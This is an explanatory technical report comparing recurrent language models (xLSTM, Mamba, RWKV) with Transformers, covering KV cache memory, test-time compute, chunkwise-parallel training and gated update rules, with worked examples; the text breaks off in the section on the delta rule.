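# Recurrent language models versus Transformers: why constant-memory generation matters for test-time compute

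## How language models generate text and what test-time compute is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To generate text, software repeatedly runs the network, picks one continuation and appends it to the text. Most current models are Transformers. A Transformer stores a record of every earlier piece of the text and reads that record at each step, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Recurrent language models, the best-known families of which are xLSTM, Mamba and RWKV, compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size and overwrite that memory at each step.

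The difference in memory use is minor for short answers. It has mattered more since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that write pages of reasoning before they answer. Advocates of recurrent models argue that fixed memory use would let the same hardware generate more of this reasoning.

### From prompt to answer

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) examines the resources that reasoning uses in code generation and bug fixing. In one example, the open-weight Transformer Qwen3-32B generated 7,430 tokens of reasoning before writing a correct 12-line solution to a problem from HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark.

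A language model processes and generates text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The 12 lines of code were 103 tokens long. Suppose the exercise statement was 300 tokens long.

The network turns each of those 300 tokens into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer of a Transformer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A recurrent model can have the same stack with a recurrent unit in place of attention. The model described in *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) has 32 such layers and 7 billion parameters. After the top layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities.

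Prefill is the phase in which the model reads the prompt. All 300 prompt tokens already exist, so the hardware can process them at once in large matrix multiplications, which suit a graphics processor (GPU) well. In the next phase, decoding, the model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. The reasoning and the code together therefore take about 7,500 sequential passes through the network.

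A server rarely generates text for just one user at a time. It groups many sequences into a batch and advances each by one token per pass, because every pass has to fetch the model's weights from memory and one fetch can serve the whole batch. But each sequence needs its own record of its earlier text, except for any opening it shares with others. The size of that record depends on the architecture.

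### Attention and the KV cache

For each token, an attention layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The key works as a label, the value as the content filed under the label, and the query as a search term. To process token t, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

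oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

Both sums run from the first token to token t, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function produces the weights. Because it exaggerates differences between scores, one good match can get nearly all the weight. If the model is about to repeat a variable name in code, a query that matches the key of the first occurrence can retrieve that exact name from thousands of tokens earlier.

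A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. Transformers store them in the KV cache, because recomputing them would mean running the whole text through the network again for every new token. Queries aren't stored because each is used only in its own step. In the programming exercise, each layer holds keys and values for 300 tokens when prefill ends and for about 7,800 by the last line of code, a 26-fold increase.

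Attention reads the whole cache at every decoding step. Step 7,000 therefore involves about seven times as many comparisons as step 1,000, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this quadratic growth in computation, together with the linear growth in memory, as the fundamental bottleneck of the Transformer. Only attention's computation grows quadratically. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation for every token, and this accounts for most of the total in a short text.

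### The recurrent state

Suppose a layer drops the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights. The output is then Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ, and the query can move outside the sum. What remains inside is a single matrix S, which the layer can update token by token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, and oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The matrix kₜvₜᵀ contains every product of an entry of the key with an entry of the value. Adding it to S stores the value under the key, and multiplying S by a query retrieves stored values. The layer can discard the key and the value after the addition. With softmax, the layer has to keep every key for future queries, because the exponential of a dot product does not separate into a query part and a key part of fixed size.

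This simplest version is linear attention, and S is its recurrent state. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the update rules of linear attention and seven refinements of it alongside that of full attention. Full attention appends a key and a value to a list that grows in proportion to the text's length. The eight recurrent rules instead modify one matrix in place. Most of the refinements add gates, which are numbers the layer computes from the current input to control how much of the old state is kept. In xLSTM 7B, each of a layer's eight heads (parallel copies of the same unit) has a matrix of 256 rows and 512 columns, and its size is the same after ten tokens as after a hundred thousand.

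All the earlier text must be stored in that space. If two keys overlap, a query for one also retrieves part of the other's value, and the layer has no access to the original text to correct the error.

In this report, "recurrent" means that a model passes a state from one token to the next. Looped, or depth-recurrent, models instead repeat some of their layers on the same token to do more computation, and they may still use attention and a growing cache. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), an announcement from the lab Thinking Machines, describes a model whose middle layers run three times per token.

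### Ways of spending compute at test time

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Developers can increase it instead of training a larger model or training one for longer, and they mostly do this by having the model generate more tokens.

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is a long chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made it standard. It lengthens a single sequence. Qwen3-32B, for example, generated about 72 tokens of reasoning for each token of its solution. In a Transformer, later tokens also take more work to generate because the model has to read a larger cache.

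Another method is to sample many attempts at the same prompt, which differ because each token is drawn at random, and choose among them. The system can return the most common answer, which works where answers are short and easy to compare, such as numbers. Or it can use a verifier, a program or second model that scores each attempt, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. Sixteen attempts at the exercise above would total about 120,000 tokens. No single sequence gets longer, but if the attempts run side by side, the server has to hold sixteen memories at once, which share only the 300-token prompt. Anthropic has used parallel attempts of this general kind for headline results. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* describes a run of Claude Opus 4.5 with "parallel test-time compute" and a 64,000-token thinking budget that outscored everyone who had taken the company's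 two-hour engineering exam for job candidates. Beck and colleagues mention that the winning attempts can also serve as training targets for the next model.

Search applies the same idea to partial solutions. The system extends several of them by a step, scores them, continues the promising ones and abandons the rest. This multiplies both the number of sequences and the number of tokens, many of which are in discarded branches. At each fork, a Transformer's branches can share the cache up to that point and then grow separately. A recurrent model copies its state, which takes the same time and memory however long the text before the fork is.

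Agents also produce long sequences. An agent is a model in a loop: it writes a command, a tool runs the command, the result is added to the text, and the model continues. According to a conference talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, such work takes 20 to 100 turns per task. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens of output and tool results, the transcript reaches 100,000 tokens by turn 50. The model generates only some of these tokens, and the tool results are processed in parallel during prefill. But a Transformer without special measures keeps all of the tokens in its cache. Teams of agents working in parallel need many such transcripts at once.

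### How long reasoning runs in 2026

The longest traces come from hard problems at the highest settings. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) asked three reasoning models to prove, for 200 pairs of short programs, that both programs compute the same sequence of integers. The median response was 60,800 tokens for MiniMax-M3, 78,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 114,000 for GLM-5.2. Responses were limited to 131,072 tokens, and GLM-5.2 reached that limit on 71 of the 200 tasks. These long responses rarely produced a proof. MiniMax-M3 proved three of the equivalences, DeepSeek-V4-Pro none and GLM-5.2 two. Most responses ended before the limit, so a higher limit would not have helped them.

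Averages over broader sets of tasks are of the same order of magnitude. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), by the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives about 110,000 output tokens per task for Qwen3.8 27B, 152,000 for Inkling 2 Mini and 158,000 for Nanbeige4.3-33B, all of which are small enough to run on a single machine. According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the index behind these figures combines nine evaluations, several of which have the model work as an agent, so the totals include many separate steps rather than single traces. Output length also varies considerably between models. The Decoder reported that, on an earlier version of the index, Inkling Small used 24,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.4 mini used 78,000.

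Test-time compute makes users wait longer for an answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took 214 seconds at its maximum setting to reach the first token of an answer, compared with a median of 16 seconds for models in its price range.

Most requests have long prompts and short outputs. In a personal blog post summarising a usage study, Buteau gives the average request as more than 6,000 tokens of prompt and only about 400 of output, after roughly fourfold growth in prompt length and nearly threefold growth in output length. Prefill is a large part of the work for such a request, so more efficient decoding of long outputs would help little. The case for constant memory therefore depends on long reasoning and agent work, which is also where developers are seeking gains in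 ability.

Some evidence suggests that the gains are real. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It is unclear how much of that rise comes from longer outputs because, as Epoch AI points out, developers also began using reinforcement learning more heavily within the same few months.

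### The argument for constant memory

When Beck and colleagues released xLSTM 7B in March 2025, they observed that recent progress on reasoning, mathematics and coding had come from using large amounts of computation at inference, which made generation speed one of the most important properties of an architecture. A recurrent model's computation grows only linearly with the length of the text, and its memory use stays constant. They wrote that this combination "allows spending more compute at test-time". If a token late in a long trace takes no more computation than an early one, the model can generate more tokens with a given amount of compute, and if each sequence takes up less memory, a given machine can run more attempts side by side.

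The recurrent model's saving in computing resources follows from the update rules, at least for texts long enough that the cache matters. Concluding that this saving leads to better answers requires assuming that an extra token of reasoning helps a recurrent model about as much as it helps a Transformer. A long derivation refers back to its own earlier results, and a model that no longer retains an intermediate result precisely after 5,000 tokens may make a mistake or spend its additional tokens deriving the result again. The saving also has to hold on real hardware. Lahoti and colleagues, who develop recurrent models themselves, concede that these models' decoding algorithms have left large parts of the processor idle.

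Researchers have responded to the growing cache in three ways. Some, like Beck and colleagues, build purely recurrent models and try to make the fixed state hold more. Others keep the Transformer but reduce what it stores or reads. A sliding window caps the cache by keeping only the most recent tokens. The sparse attention methods that Deng and colleagues list, NSA and DSA, still store all earlier tokens but attend to only a few of them at each step. A third group builds hybrid models, in which some layers are recurrent and others use attention. According to Lahoti and colleagues, large hybrids from developers such as NVIDIA, Tencent and the Kimi team already match pure Transformers and are much more efficient.

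## How a gated recurrence trains in parallel and generates one token at a time

Recurrent networks were generating text with a fixed-size memory long before Transformers, which displaced them after 2017. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, name training speed as a key reason. Attention processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel, while a classic recurrent network processes them one by one, which is too slow for training large models. xLSTM 7B, for example, was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192.

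Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors in predicting the next token at every position of an existing text. Because the model doesn't have to generate the text, all of it is available from the start, as in prefill, and the task doesn't require processing the tokens in any particular order. The older networks had to process them in order because of their equations.

### Why the LSTM was slow to train

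The long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has a cell state c and a hidden state h. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, write its update for token t as follows:

fₜ = σ(U hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ, and hₜ = oₜ ⊙ cₜ

Here xₜ is the input, U and V are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates iₜ and oₜ and the new content zₜ have formulas like the one for fₜ, with their own weights.

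Each of these formulas contains hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the first token. Software can compute V xₜ for all tokens in advance with one large matrix multiplication, but it has to multiply U by the hidden states one step at a time. A text of 8,192 tokens therefore takes 8,192 small multiplications in a row, each of which leaves most of a GPU idle. Developers can fill the GPU by training on many texts at once, but memory use then grows with the number of texts.

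Careful engineering reduces the delay but doesn't remove it. In *FlashRNN*, Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter (2024) wrote LSTM code that keeps the recurrent weights in the GPU's registers, its fastest memory. They trained models of about 165 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using eight H100 GPUs. The Transformer took 2.9 hours, their LSTMs took between 5.9 and 10.8 hours, and an LSTM using NVIDIA's library took 4.5 hours. The LSTMs also predicted text less well than the Transformer.

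### What a linear update changes

Suppose the state update instead has the form hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, and the layer computes Aₜ and uₜ from the current input alone. Two consecutive updates then merge into a single update of the same form:

hₜ₊₁ = Aₜ₊₁(Aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ) + uₜ₊₁ = (Aₜ₊₁Aₜ)hₜ₋₁ + (Aₜ₊₁uₜ + uₜ₊₁)

Neither bracket on the right contains a state, so the GPU can compute both before it has hₜ₋₁. In a parallel scan, one part of the GPU merges updates 1 and 2 while another merges updates 3 and 4, and the next round merges the results.

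*Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which an ordinary loop starts from u₀ and takes three steps to reach x₃ = A₃A₂A₁u₀ + A₃A₂u₁ + A₃u₂ + u₃. A scan takes two steps because it computes A₁u₀ + u₁ and A₃u₂ + u₃ at the same time, then combines them. In general, the number of steps in a scan is the base-2 logarithm of the text's length, so 8,192 tokens take 13 steps.

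This merging does not work for the LSTM, because its hidden state passes through a squashing function at every step, and two nested squashing functions do not reduce to one. The expression for a later state therefore gets longer with each token.

Only the dependence on the old state has to be linear. A gate can still be a sigmoid of the current input, because that input comes from the layer below, which has already processed every token. If a gate depended on the old state, the update would multiply the state by a function of itself, so it would no longer be linear. The whole network can still respond nonlinearly to earlier text because there are nonlinear operations between the layers. Martin and Cundy observe that the nonlinear depth of such a network is its number of layers, whereas in an LSTM it grows with the length of the text.

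For a recurrence with 32 features, they measured their parallel code running about 42 times as fast as serial code on sequences of 65,536 elements and three times as fast at 4,096. At 16 elements it was far slower, because the scan makes several passes over the data. Complete networks trained up to nine times as fast.

*xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) introduces two kinds of layer. The sLSTM feeds its hidden state into the next step's gates, so it has to run sequentially. The mLSTM drops those connections so that it can train in parallel. xLSTM 7B uses only mLSTM layers.

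### The same layer as a recurrence and as attention

The mLSTM's state is a matrix C, and its core update is

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜkₜvₜᵀ, with output hₜ = Cₜᵀqₜ

This is the linear attention of the previous section, where the state had the letter S, plus two gates. The forget gate fₜ is a number that scales the old state, and the input gate iₜ is a number that scales the new entry. (The full mLSTM also rescales its output, which makes no difference to the argument.)

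Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives

C₁ = i₁k₁v₁ᵀ

C₂ = f₂i₁k₁v₁ᵀ + i₂k₂v₂ᵀ

C₃ = f₃f₂i₁k₁v₁ᵀ + f₃i₂k₂v₂ᵀ + i₃k₃v₃ᵀ

Each key–value pair shrinks by every forget gate that comes after it. Let Mₜₛ be the factor that remains at token t for the pair from token s:

Mₜₛ = fₜ · fₜ₋₁ · … · fₛ₊₁ · iₛ for s < t, and Mₜₜ = iₜ

Then Cₜ is the sum of Mₜₛkₛvₛᵀ over all tokens s up to t. To get the output, multiply the transposed state by the query. Since (kₛvₛᵀ)ᵀqₜ equals (qₜ·kₛ)vₛ, the result is

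hₜ = Σₛ Mₜₛ (qₜ·kₛ) vₛ

Now put the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V with one row per token, and set Mₜₛ to zero wherever s is later than t. The outputs for the entire text are

H = (M ⊙ QKᵀ)V

This is masked attention without the softmax. QKᵀ contains the score of every query against every key, M removes later tokens and reduces the weight of earlier ones, and multiplying by V sums the values using the resulting weights. The formula contains no state, so no token has to wait for the one before it. The GPU needs only two large matrix multiplications and one entry-by-entry product.

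Two differences from ordinary attention remain. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, and an old token's score depends on the gates of all the tokens since. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) describes this mask as a substitute for positional embeddings, which tell a Transformer where each token is. The gates come from the input, so the text determines how quickly the influence of old tokens fades.

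### A three-token example

Suppose three tokens have the keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0) and the values 2, 3 and 5. Every forget gate is 0.5 and every input gate is 1. Each value is a single number, so the state is a pair of numbers, one for each entry of the key.

| Token | Key | Value | Half of the old state | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0,1) | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
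| 3 | (1,0) | 5 | (0.5, 1.5) | (5.5, 1.5) |

If the last query is (1,0), it reads the first entry of the final state, and the output is 5.5.

The attention formula uses the same numbers without building a state. The query's dot products with the three keys are 1, 0 and 1. The mask entries are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, because two forget gates follow the first token, one follows the second and none follows the third. Multiplying the dot products by the mask entries gives weights of 0.25, 0 and 1, so the output is 0.25 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 5.5.

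Both routes return a blend. The layer stored 2 and later 5 under the same key, and the query retrieves neither of them exactly.

### Training in chunks

Neither route is ideal for training on long texts. For one head with keys of length N and values of length P, the attention formula takes about 2T²(N + P) arithmetic operations to read a text of T tokens, so it grows quadratically with T, as in a Transformer. The recurrence takes only about 5NP operations per token, or 5TNP in all, by Lahoti and colleagues' count for Mamba.

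*Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why the recurrence is nevertheless slow on a GPU. Its entry-by-entry operations can't use tensor cores, the GPU units that specialise in matrix multiplication. On an A100, tensor cores can multiply half-precision matrices roughly 16 times as fast as the ordinary cores. A basic implementation also writes the state to memory after every token. In xLSTM 7B, the states of one layer take up about 4 megabytes, so storing them at all 8,192 positions of one training text would take 34 gigabytes per layer, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The parallel scan avoids the long wait but also has to compute the state at every token.

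The chunkwise-parallel form combines the two routes. It splits the text into chunks of L tokens, uses the attention formula inside each chunk, and uses the recurrence only to carry a state from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu's version has four steps:

1. Apply the attention formula to each chunk's own tokens, as if no text came before them.
2. Compute the state that each chunk would leave behind if it started from an empty one. This takes one matrix multiplication, with each key–value pair scaled by the forget gates between it and the end of the chunk.
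3. Go through the chunks in order. At each one, multiply the incoming state by the product of the chunk's forget gates and add the chunk's own state from step 2.
4. Multiply each query by the state that entered its chunk, scaled by the forget gates up to that token. Add the result to the output of step 1.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 run on all chunks at once and consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Step 3 is sequential, but it has only T/L stages, each with little arithmetic. In the three-token example with chunks of two, the first chunk leaves the state (1, 3). The third token gets 0.5 × 1 from that state and 5 from its own chunk, for a total of 5.5, as before.

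Lahoti and colleagues count 2TL(N + P) operations within the chunks and about 4TNP for the work that goes through the states. If the chunk length, key length and value length all equal N, each part comes to 4TN², for a total of 8TN², which grows in proportion to the text's length. The table compares the three forms for one head with N = P = L = 128 and a text of 8,192 tokens.

| Form | Operations | In the example | State updates in sequence |
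|---|---|---|---|
| Fully parallel | 2T²(N + P) | 34 billion | 0 |
| Step by step | about 5TNP | 0.7 billion | 8,192 |
| Chunkwise-parallel | 2TL(N + P) + 4TNP | 1.1 billion | 64 |

The chunkwise form does about 60% more arithmetic than the recurrence, but GPUs do that kind of arithmetic quickly. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the arithmetic in the fully parallel form and doubles it in the other two.

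Training software computes gradients, which measure how each weight affected the errors, by working backwards from the last token to the first. Martin and Cundy show that for a linear recurrence this backward pass is itself a linear recurrence, so the same parallel algorithms apply.

The algorithm is the recurrence when the chunk length L is 1 and the attention formula when L = T. Increasing L reduces the number of states to write and read back but adds quadratic work. Yang and colleagues found that storing the chunk states raised memory use by 10 to 20%, so by default their software discards the states and recomputes them in the backward pass.

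Their chunks also had to fit into the GPU's small on-chip memory, which typically limited them to 64 tokens. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit by dividing the work inside each chunk into smaller tiles. In their tests on texts of 8,192 tokens, mLSTM layers ran fastest with chunks of 128 to 256 tokens. On H100 GPUs, their training code was more than twice as fast as Mamba-2's at every length they tried, and on longer texts it was faster than FlashAttention 3, a highly optimised implementation of ordinary attention. These timings cover only the recurrent or attention operation. A complete model speeds up less because its feed-forward parts take the same time either way.

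### Switching to generation

After training, the same weights work in either form. During prefill, the server runs the chunkwise algorithm over the prompt and keeps only each layer's final state. During decoding, it switches to the recurrence and continues from that state. The two forms give mathematically identical outputs, but in practice the order of operations affects rounding. In *Tiled Flash Linear Attention*, Beck and colleagues report that for some head sizes the training loss spiked with their large-chunk code but not with their small-chunk code.

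Decoding remains sequential, so it is much slower than prefill. In a benchmark from *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post by Mamba-3's developers, a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 model processed 128 sequences at once on one H100. It read 16,384 tokens per sequence in about 16 seconds, and generating another 16,384 per sequence took about 124 seconds.

### What parallel training gives up

Linearity limits what a layer can compute. In *FlashRNN*, Pöppel and colleagues trained several networks to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, then tested them on longer strings. The LSTM and sLSTM were right every time, while Mamba and the mLSTM scored 56% and 54%, close to guessing. Lahoti and colleagues solve the same task with a linear update that rotates the state, so linearity alone does not explain the failures. The sLSTM avoids the restriction, and its developers report that it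 is typically less than two times slower than the mLSTM.

The transition, the factor that multiplies the old state, also has to be simple. Applying a full n × n matrix to a state vector takes about n² operations, but merging two such matrices takes about n³. Martin and Cundy point out that this extra computation can outweigh the savings from parallelism, so they allow only diagonal matrices, which scale each entry of the state separately and take about n operations to merge.

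Lahoti and colleagues describe how later models simplified the matrices, from complex structured ones in S4, an early state space model, to a real diagonal in Mamba and a single number per head in Mamba-2. With a single number, the fading between two tokens is one mask entry, and the attention formula above applies directly. With a full diagonal, each entry of the key fades at its own rate, and the algorithm must track every rate. Dao and Gu chose the single number, accepting a slight loss of expressive power for faster training. *Mamba-3 Part 1* describes that choice as a bet that training was the largest bottleneck, and adds that it left too little arithmetic in each decoding step to keep the GPU busy.

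Danieli and colleagues avoid the first restriction but not the second. They treat the states at all positions as the unknowns in one large system of equations and solve it with Newton's method. Each round starts with a guess for every state, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around that guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan. The solution becomes the guess for the next round. For a model that is already linear, one round gives the exact answer. For their modified versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a related network, three rounds were always enough.

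The method ran up to 665 times as fast as a naive sequential implementation. Danieli and colleagues used it to train nonlinear models of 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as Transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size. However, the linear approximation contains a matrix for every token, and merging full matrices would again take too much computation, so the team redesigned both networks to give these matrices a simple structure. Other designs may not converge quickly, and in the worst case the method needs as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it slower than an ordinary loop.

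Even with a linear update and a simple transition, some work remains sequential because each chunk needs the state from the one before it. When a text is too long for one GPU, the GPUs have to pass states to one another, but they transfer little data because the state does not grow with the length of the text.

### From linear attention to today's kernels

*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced linear attention, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function with positive entries. The paper's models trained in parallel and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast as a standard Transformer.

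The early versions had no gates and, according to Yang and colleagues, often performed much worse than ordinary attention in language modelling. RetNet (2023) added a forget factor that was the same for every token. Yang and colleagues computed the gates from the input and showed that the chunkwise algorithm still worked. Their models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, were competitive with a LLaMA-style Transformer.

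State space models developed separately, out of control theory. Mamba, the best known, used a scan that did not use tensor cores. In 2024, Dao and Gu connected the two lines of work by proving that a state space model with a single decay number per step computes the same function as masked attention without softmax. They named this correspondence structured state space duality. Under it, the state space quantities C, B and X are the queries, keys and values, respectively.

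The duality let Mamba-2 use the chunkwise algorithm. Its core layer ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's while allowing a state eight times as large. The layer was as fast as FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and six times as fast at 16,000.

These speeds depend on kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. Much research on new recurrent layers uses the open-source flash-linear-attention library, which combines PyTorch code with kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. The xLSTM 7B developers released their own Triton kernels, with separate ones for training and generation. The standard version of Mamba-3 uses Triton for prefill. Mamba-3 decodes with CuTe DSL, which gives programmers finer control over the hardware.

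In October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described new kernels for Mamba-2, an older model, that it had optimised with the trading firm Jane Street. All three closely follow the chunkwise algorithm. One computes running sums of the logarithms of the forget factors, so that the logarithm of their product between any two tokens is the difference between two sums. Another carries the state from chunk to chunk, and the third combines that state with the attention inside each chunk to produce the output. The kernels cover only the forward pass, which is enough for prefill, but training also needs kernels for the gradients.

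## The update rules of xLSTM, Mamba and RWKV, and what each can track

To train in parallel, a recurrent layer needs an update that is linear in the old state and transitions that can be combined with little computation. Designers can still choose how quickly old entries fade, how strongly the layer writes new ones, and whether it can delete or reverse what it has stored. These choices affect how well the layer recalls details and determine whether it can keep an exact running result as it reads, such as whether a count is odd or even.

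The parallel layers of all three families have an update of the form

Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + new entry

and read the state by computing Sₜᵀqₜ. The state S has one row for each entry of a key and one column for each entry of a value, and Aₜ is the transition. The original papers use different letters, and some transpose the matrix, so the equations below differ from theirs in form only.

### xLSTM: separate gates for keeping and writing

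In this notation, the mLSTM's update from the previous section is

Sₜ = fₜSₜ₋₁ + iₜkₜvₜᵀ

The transition is the forget gate fₜ. Because the input gate iₜ is separate from it, the layer can keep nearly all of the old state and either write a new entry at full strength or write nothing for the current token.

Each gate starts as a raw score, f̃ₜ or ĩₜ, a learned linear function of the input. The forget gate passes its score through a sigmoid, so it stays between 0 and 1. The input gate is exp(ĩₜ), which has no upper limit. A token with a score of 3 therefore enters the state with about 20 times the weight of a token with a score of 0. This lets one important token outweigh many earlier ones under the same key.

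With such large weights, the readout could grow without limit. The mLSTM therefore also keeps a normaliser, a vector that adds up the keys using the same gates, and divides by it:

nₜ = fₜnₜ₋₁ + iₜkₜ

h̃ₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ / max(|nₜᵀqₜ|, 1)

The full formula also divides the query by a constant. In the three-token example of the previous section, the layer stored 2 and later 5 under the same key and returned 5.5. The normaliser's first entry is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the normalised result is 5.5 / 1.25 = 4.4, a weighted average of 2 and 5. If the third token's score were 3 instead of 0, the result would be 4.96.

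The exponential can also exceed the range of the number format. A score of 100 gives about 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit number. The mLSTM avoids this with a stabiliser mₜ, which tracks the largest exponent so far, reduced by any forgetting since:

mₜ = max(log σ(f̃ₜ) + mₜ₋₁, ĩₜ)

fₜ = exp(log σ(f̃ₜ) + mₜ₋₁ − mₜ), and iₜ = exp(ĩₜ − mₜ)

Neither gate can now exceed 1. The stabiliser multiplies both S and n by exp(−mₜ). This factor cancels when the layer divides one by the other, so the stabiliser doesn't change the output, provided that the 1 in the denominator also becomes exp(−mₜ). Finally, the layer normalises h̃ₜ and multiplies it by an output gate, a vector of values between 0 and 1 that controls how much of each entry reaches the rest of the network.

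Beck and colleagues found that the earlier xLSTM design often became unstable early in training at 7 billion parameters, with large spikes in the gradients and the loss. They passed the raw scores of the input and forget gates through 15·tanh(x/15), which keeps them between −15 and 15. They also started the input gate's bias near −10, so each token initially enters the state with a weight of about 0.00005, and switched to RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation, at the input of each layer. The final training run had two brief loss spikes, both early on.

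The cap doesn't noticeably restrict how long the layer can remember. At a score of 15 the forget gate is about 0.0000003 below 1, so an entry would take more than two million tokens to fade by half. When Beck and colleagues replaced the input gate with a constant, results fell only slightly on standard benchmarks but significantly on long-context tests.

### Mamba: one step size for both

State space models begin with an equation for continuous time, in which the state decays at a rate ρ while the input adds to it. To apply the equation to text, the layer treats each token as lasting for a time Δₜ, the step size, which it computes from the input. In Mamba-2 the update is

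Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + Δₜkₜvₜᵀ, where αₜ = exp(−ρΔₜ)

The step size controls both forgetting and writing. With ρ = 1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and gives the new entry a weight of 0.01, while a step of 2 keeps 14% and gives the new entry a weight of 2. No gate controls writing alone, as the input gate does in the mLSTM. However, a larger key or value also strengthens the write, and heads with a small ρ forget slowly at any step size. In Mamba-2, ρ is the same for every token. Mamba-3 computes it from the input, although Lahoti and colleagues found that this made little difference.

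Mamba-3 changes the update in two ways. Mamba-2's weight of Δₜ comes from Euler's rule, which treats the input as constant throughout the step. Lahoti and colleagues replace it with a trapezoidal rule, which combines the inputs at the start and the end of the step:

Sₜ = αₜ(Sₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ)Δₜkₜ₋₁vₜ₋₁ᵀ) + λₜΔₜkₜvₜᵀ

The layer computes λₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the input. Setting λₜ to 1 gives Mamba-2's update, and setting it to 1/2 gives the classical trapezoidal rule, which approximates the continuous equation more accurately. But in the paper's tests, models did better when λₜ could differ from 1/2, so numerical accuracy is probably not the main benefit.

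The new rule also lets every update combine two neighbouring tokens. Most recurrent language models do this with a short convolution, a separate operation that mixes each token with the few before it. A 440-million-parameter Mamba-3 with the trapezoidal rule and learned biases on the keys and queries reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.72. Adding the convolution back worsened the perplexity slightly, to 15.85.

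The second change is a rotation. Mamba-3 groups the rows of the state into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the current token. If Rₜ is the matrix that performs these turns, the update becomes

Sₜ = αₜRₜ(Sₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ)Δₜkₜ₋₁vₜ₋₁ᵀ) + λₜΔₜkₜvₜᵀ

Rotating the whole state at every token would slow the layer down, so Mamba-3's software instead rotates each key and query by the total angle accumulated up to its token. In the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between their total angles remains, which equals the rotation the state would have undergone between the two tokens. Mamba-3 can therefore keep Mamba-2's simple state decay and training algorithm. Many Transformers rotate keys and queries in a similar way, known as rotary position embedding (RoPE), but their angles depend only on a token's position, while Mamba-3's depend on the text.

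Mamba-3 also has an optional multi-input, multi-output version, which does more arithmetic per step on a state of the same size.

### The delta rule, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7

A single decay factor fades everything in a head equally, so if a variable in the text changes value, the layer can't remove the old value without also losing unrelated entries. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call decay "a blunt tool" for this reason in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*.

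The delta rule, which DeltaNet brought to this kind of layer in 2021, replaces the value under one key. The layer first reads what it has stored under the new key, which is Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ. It then writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

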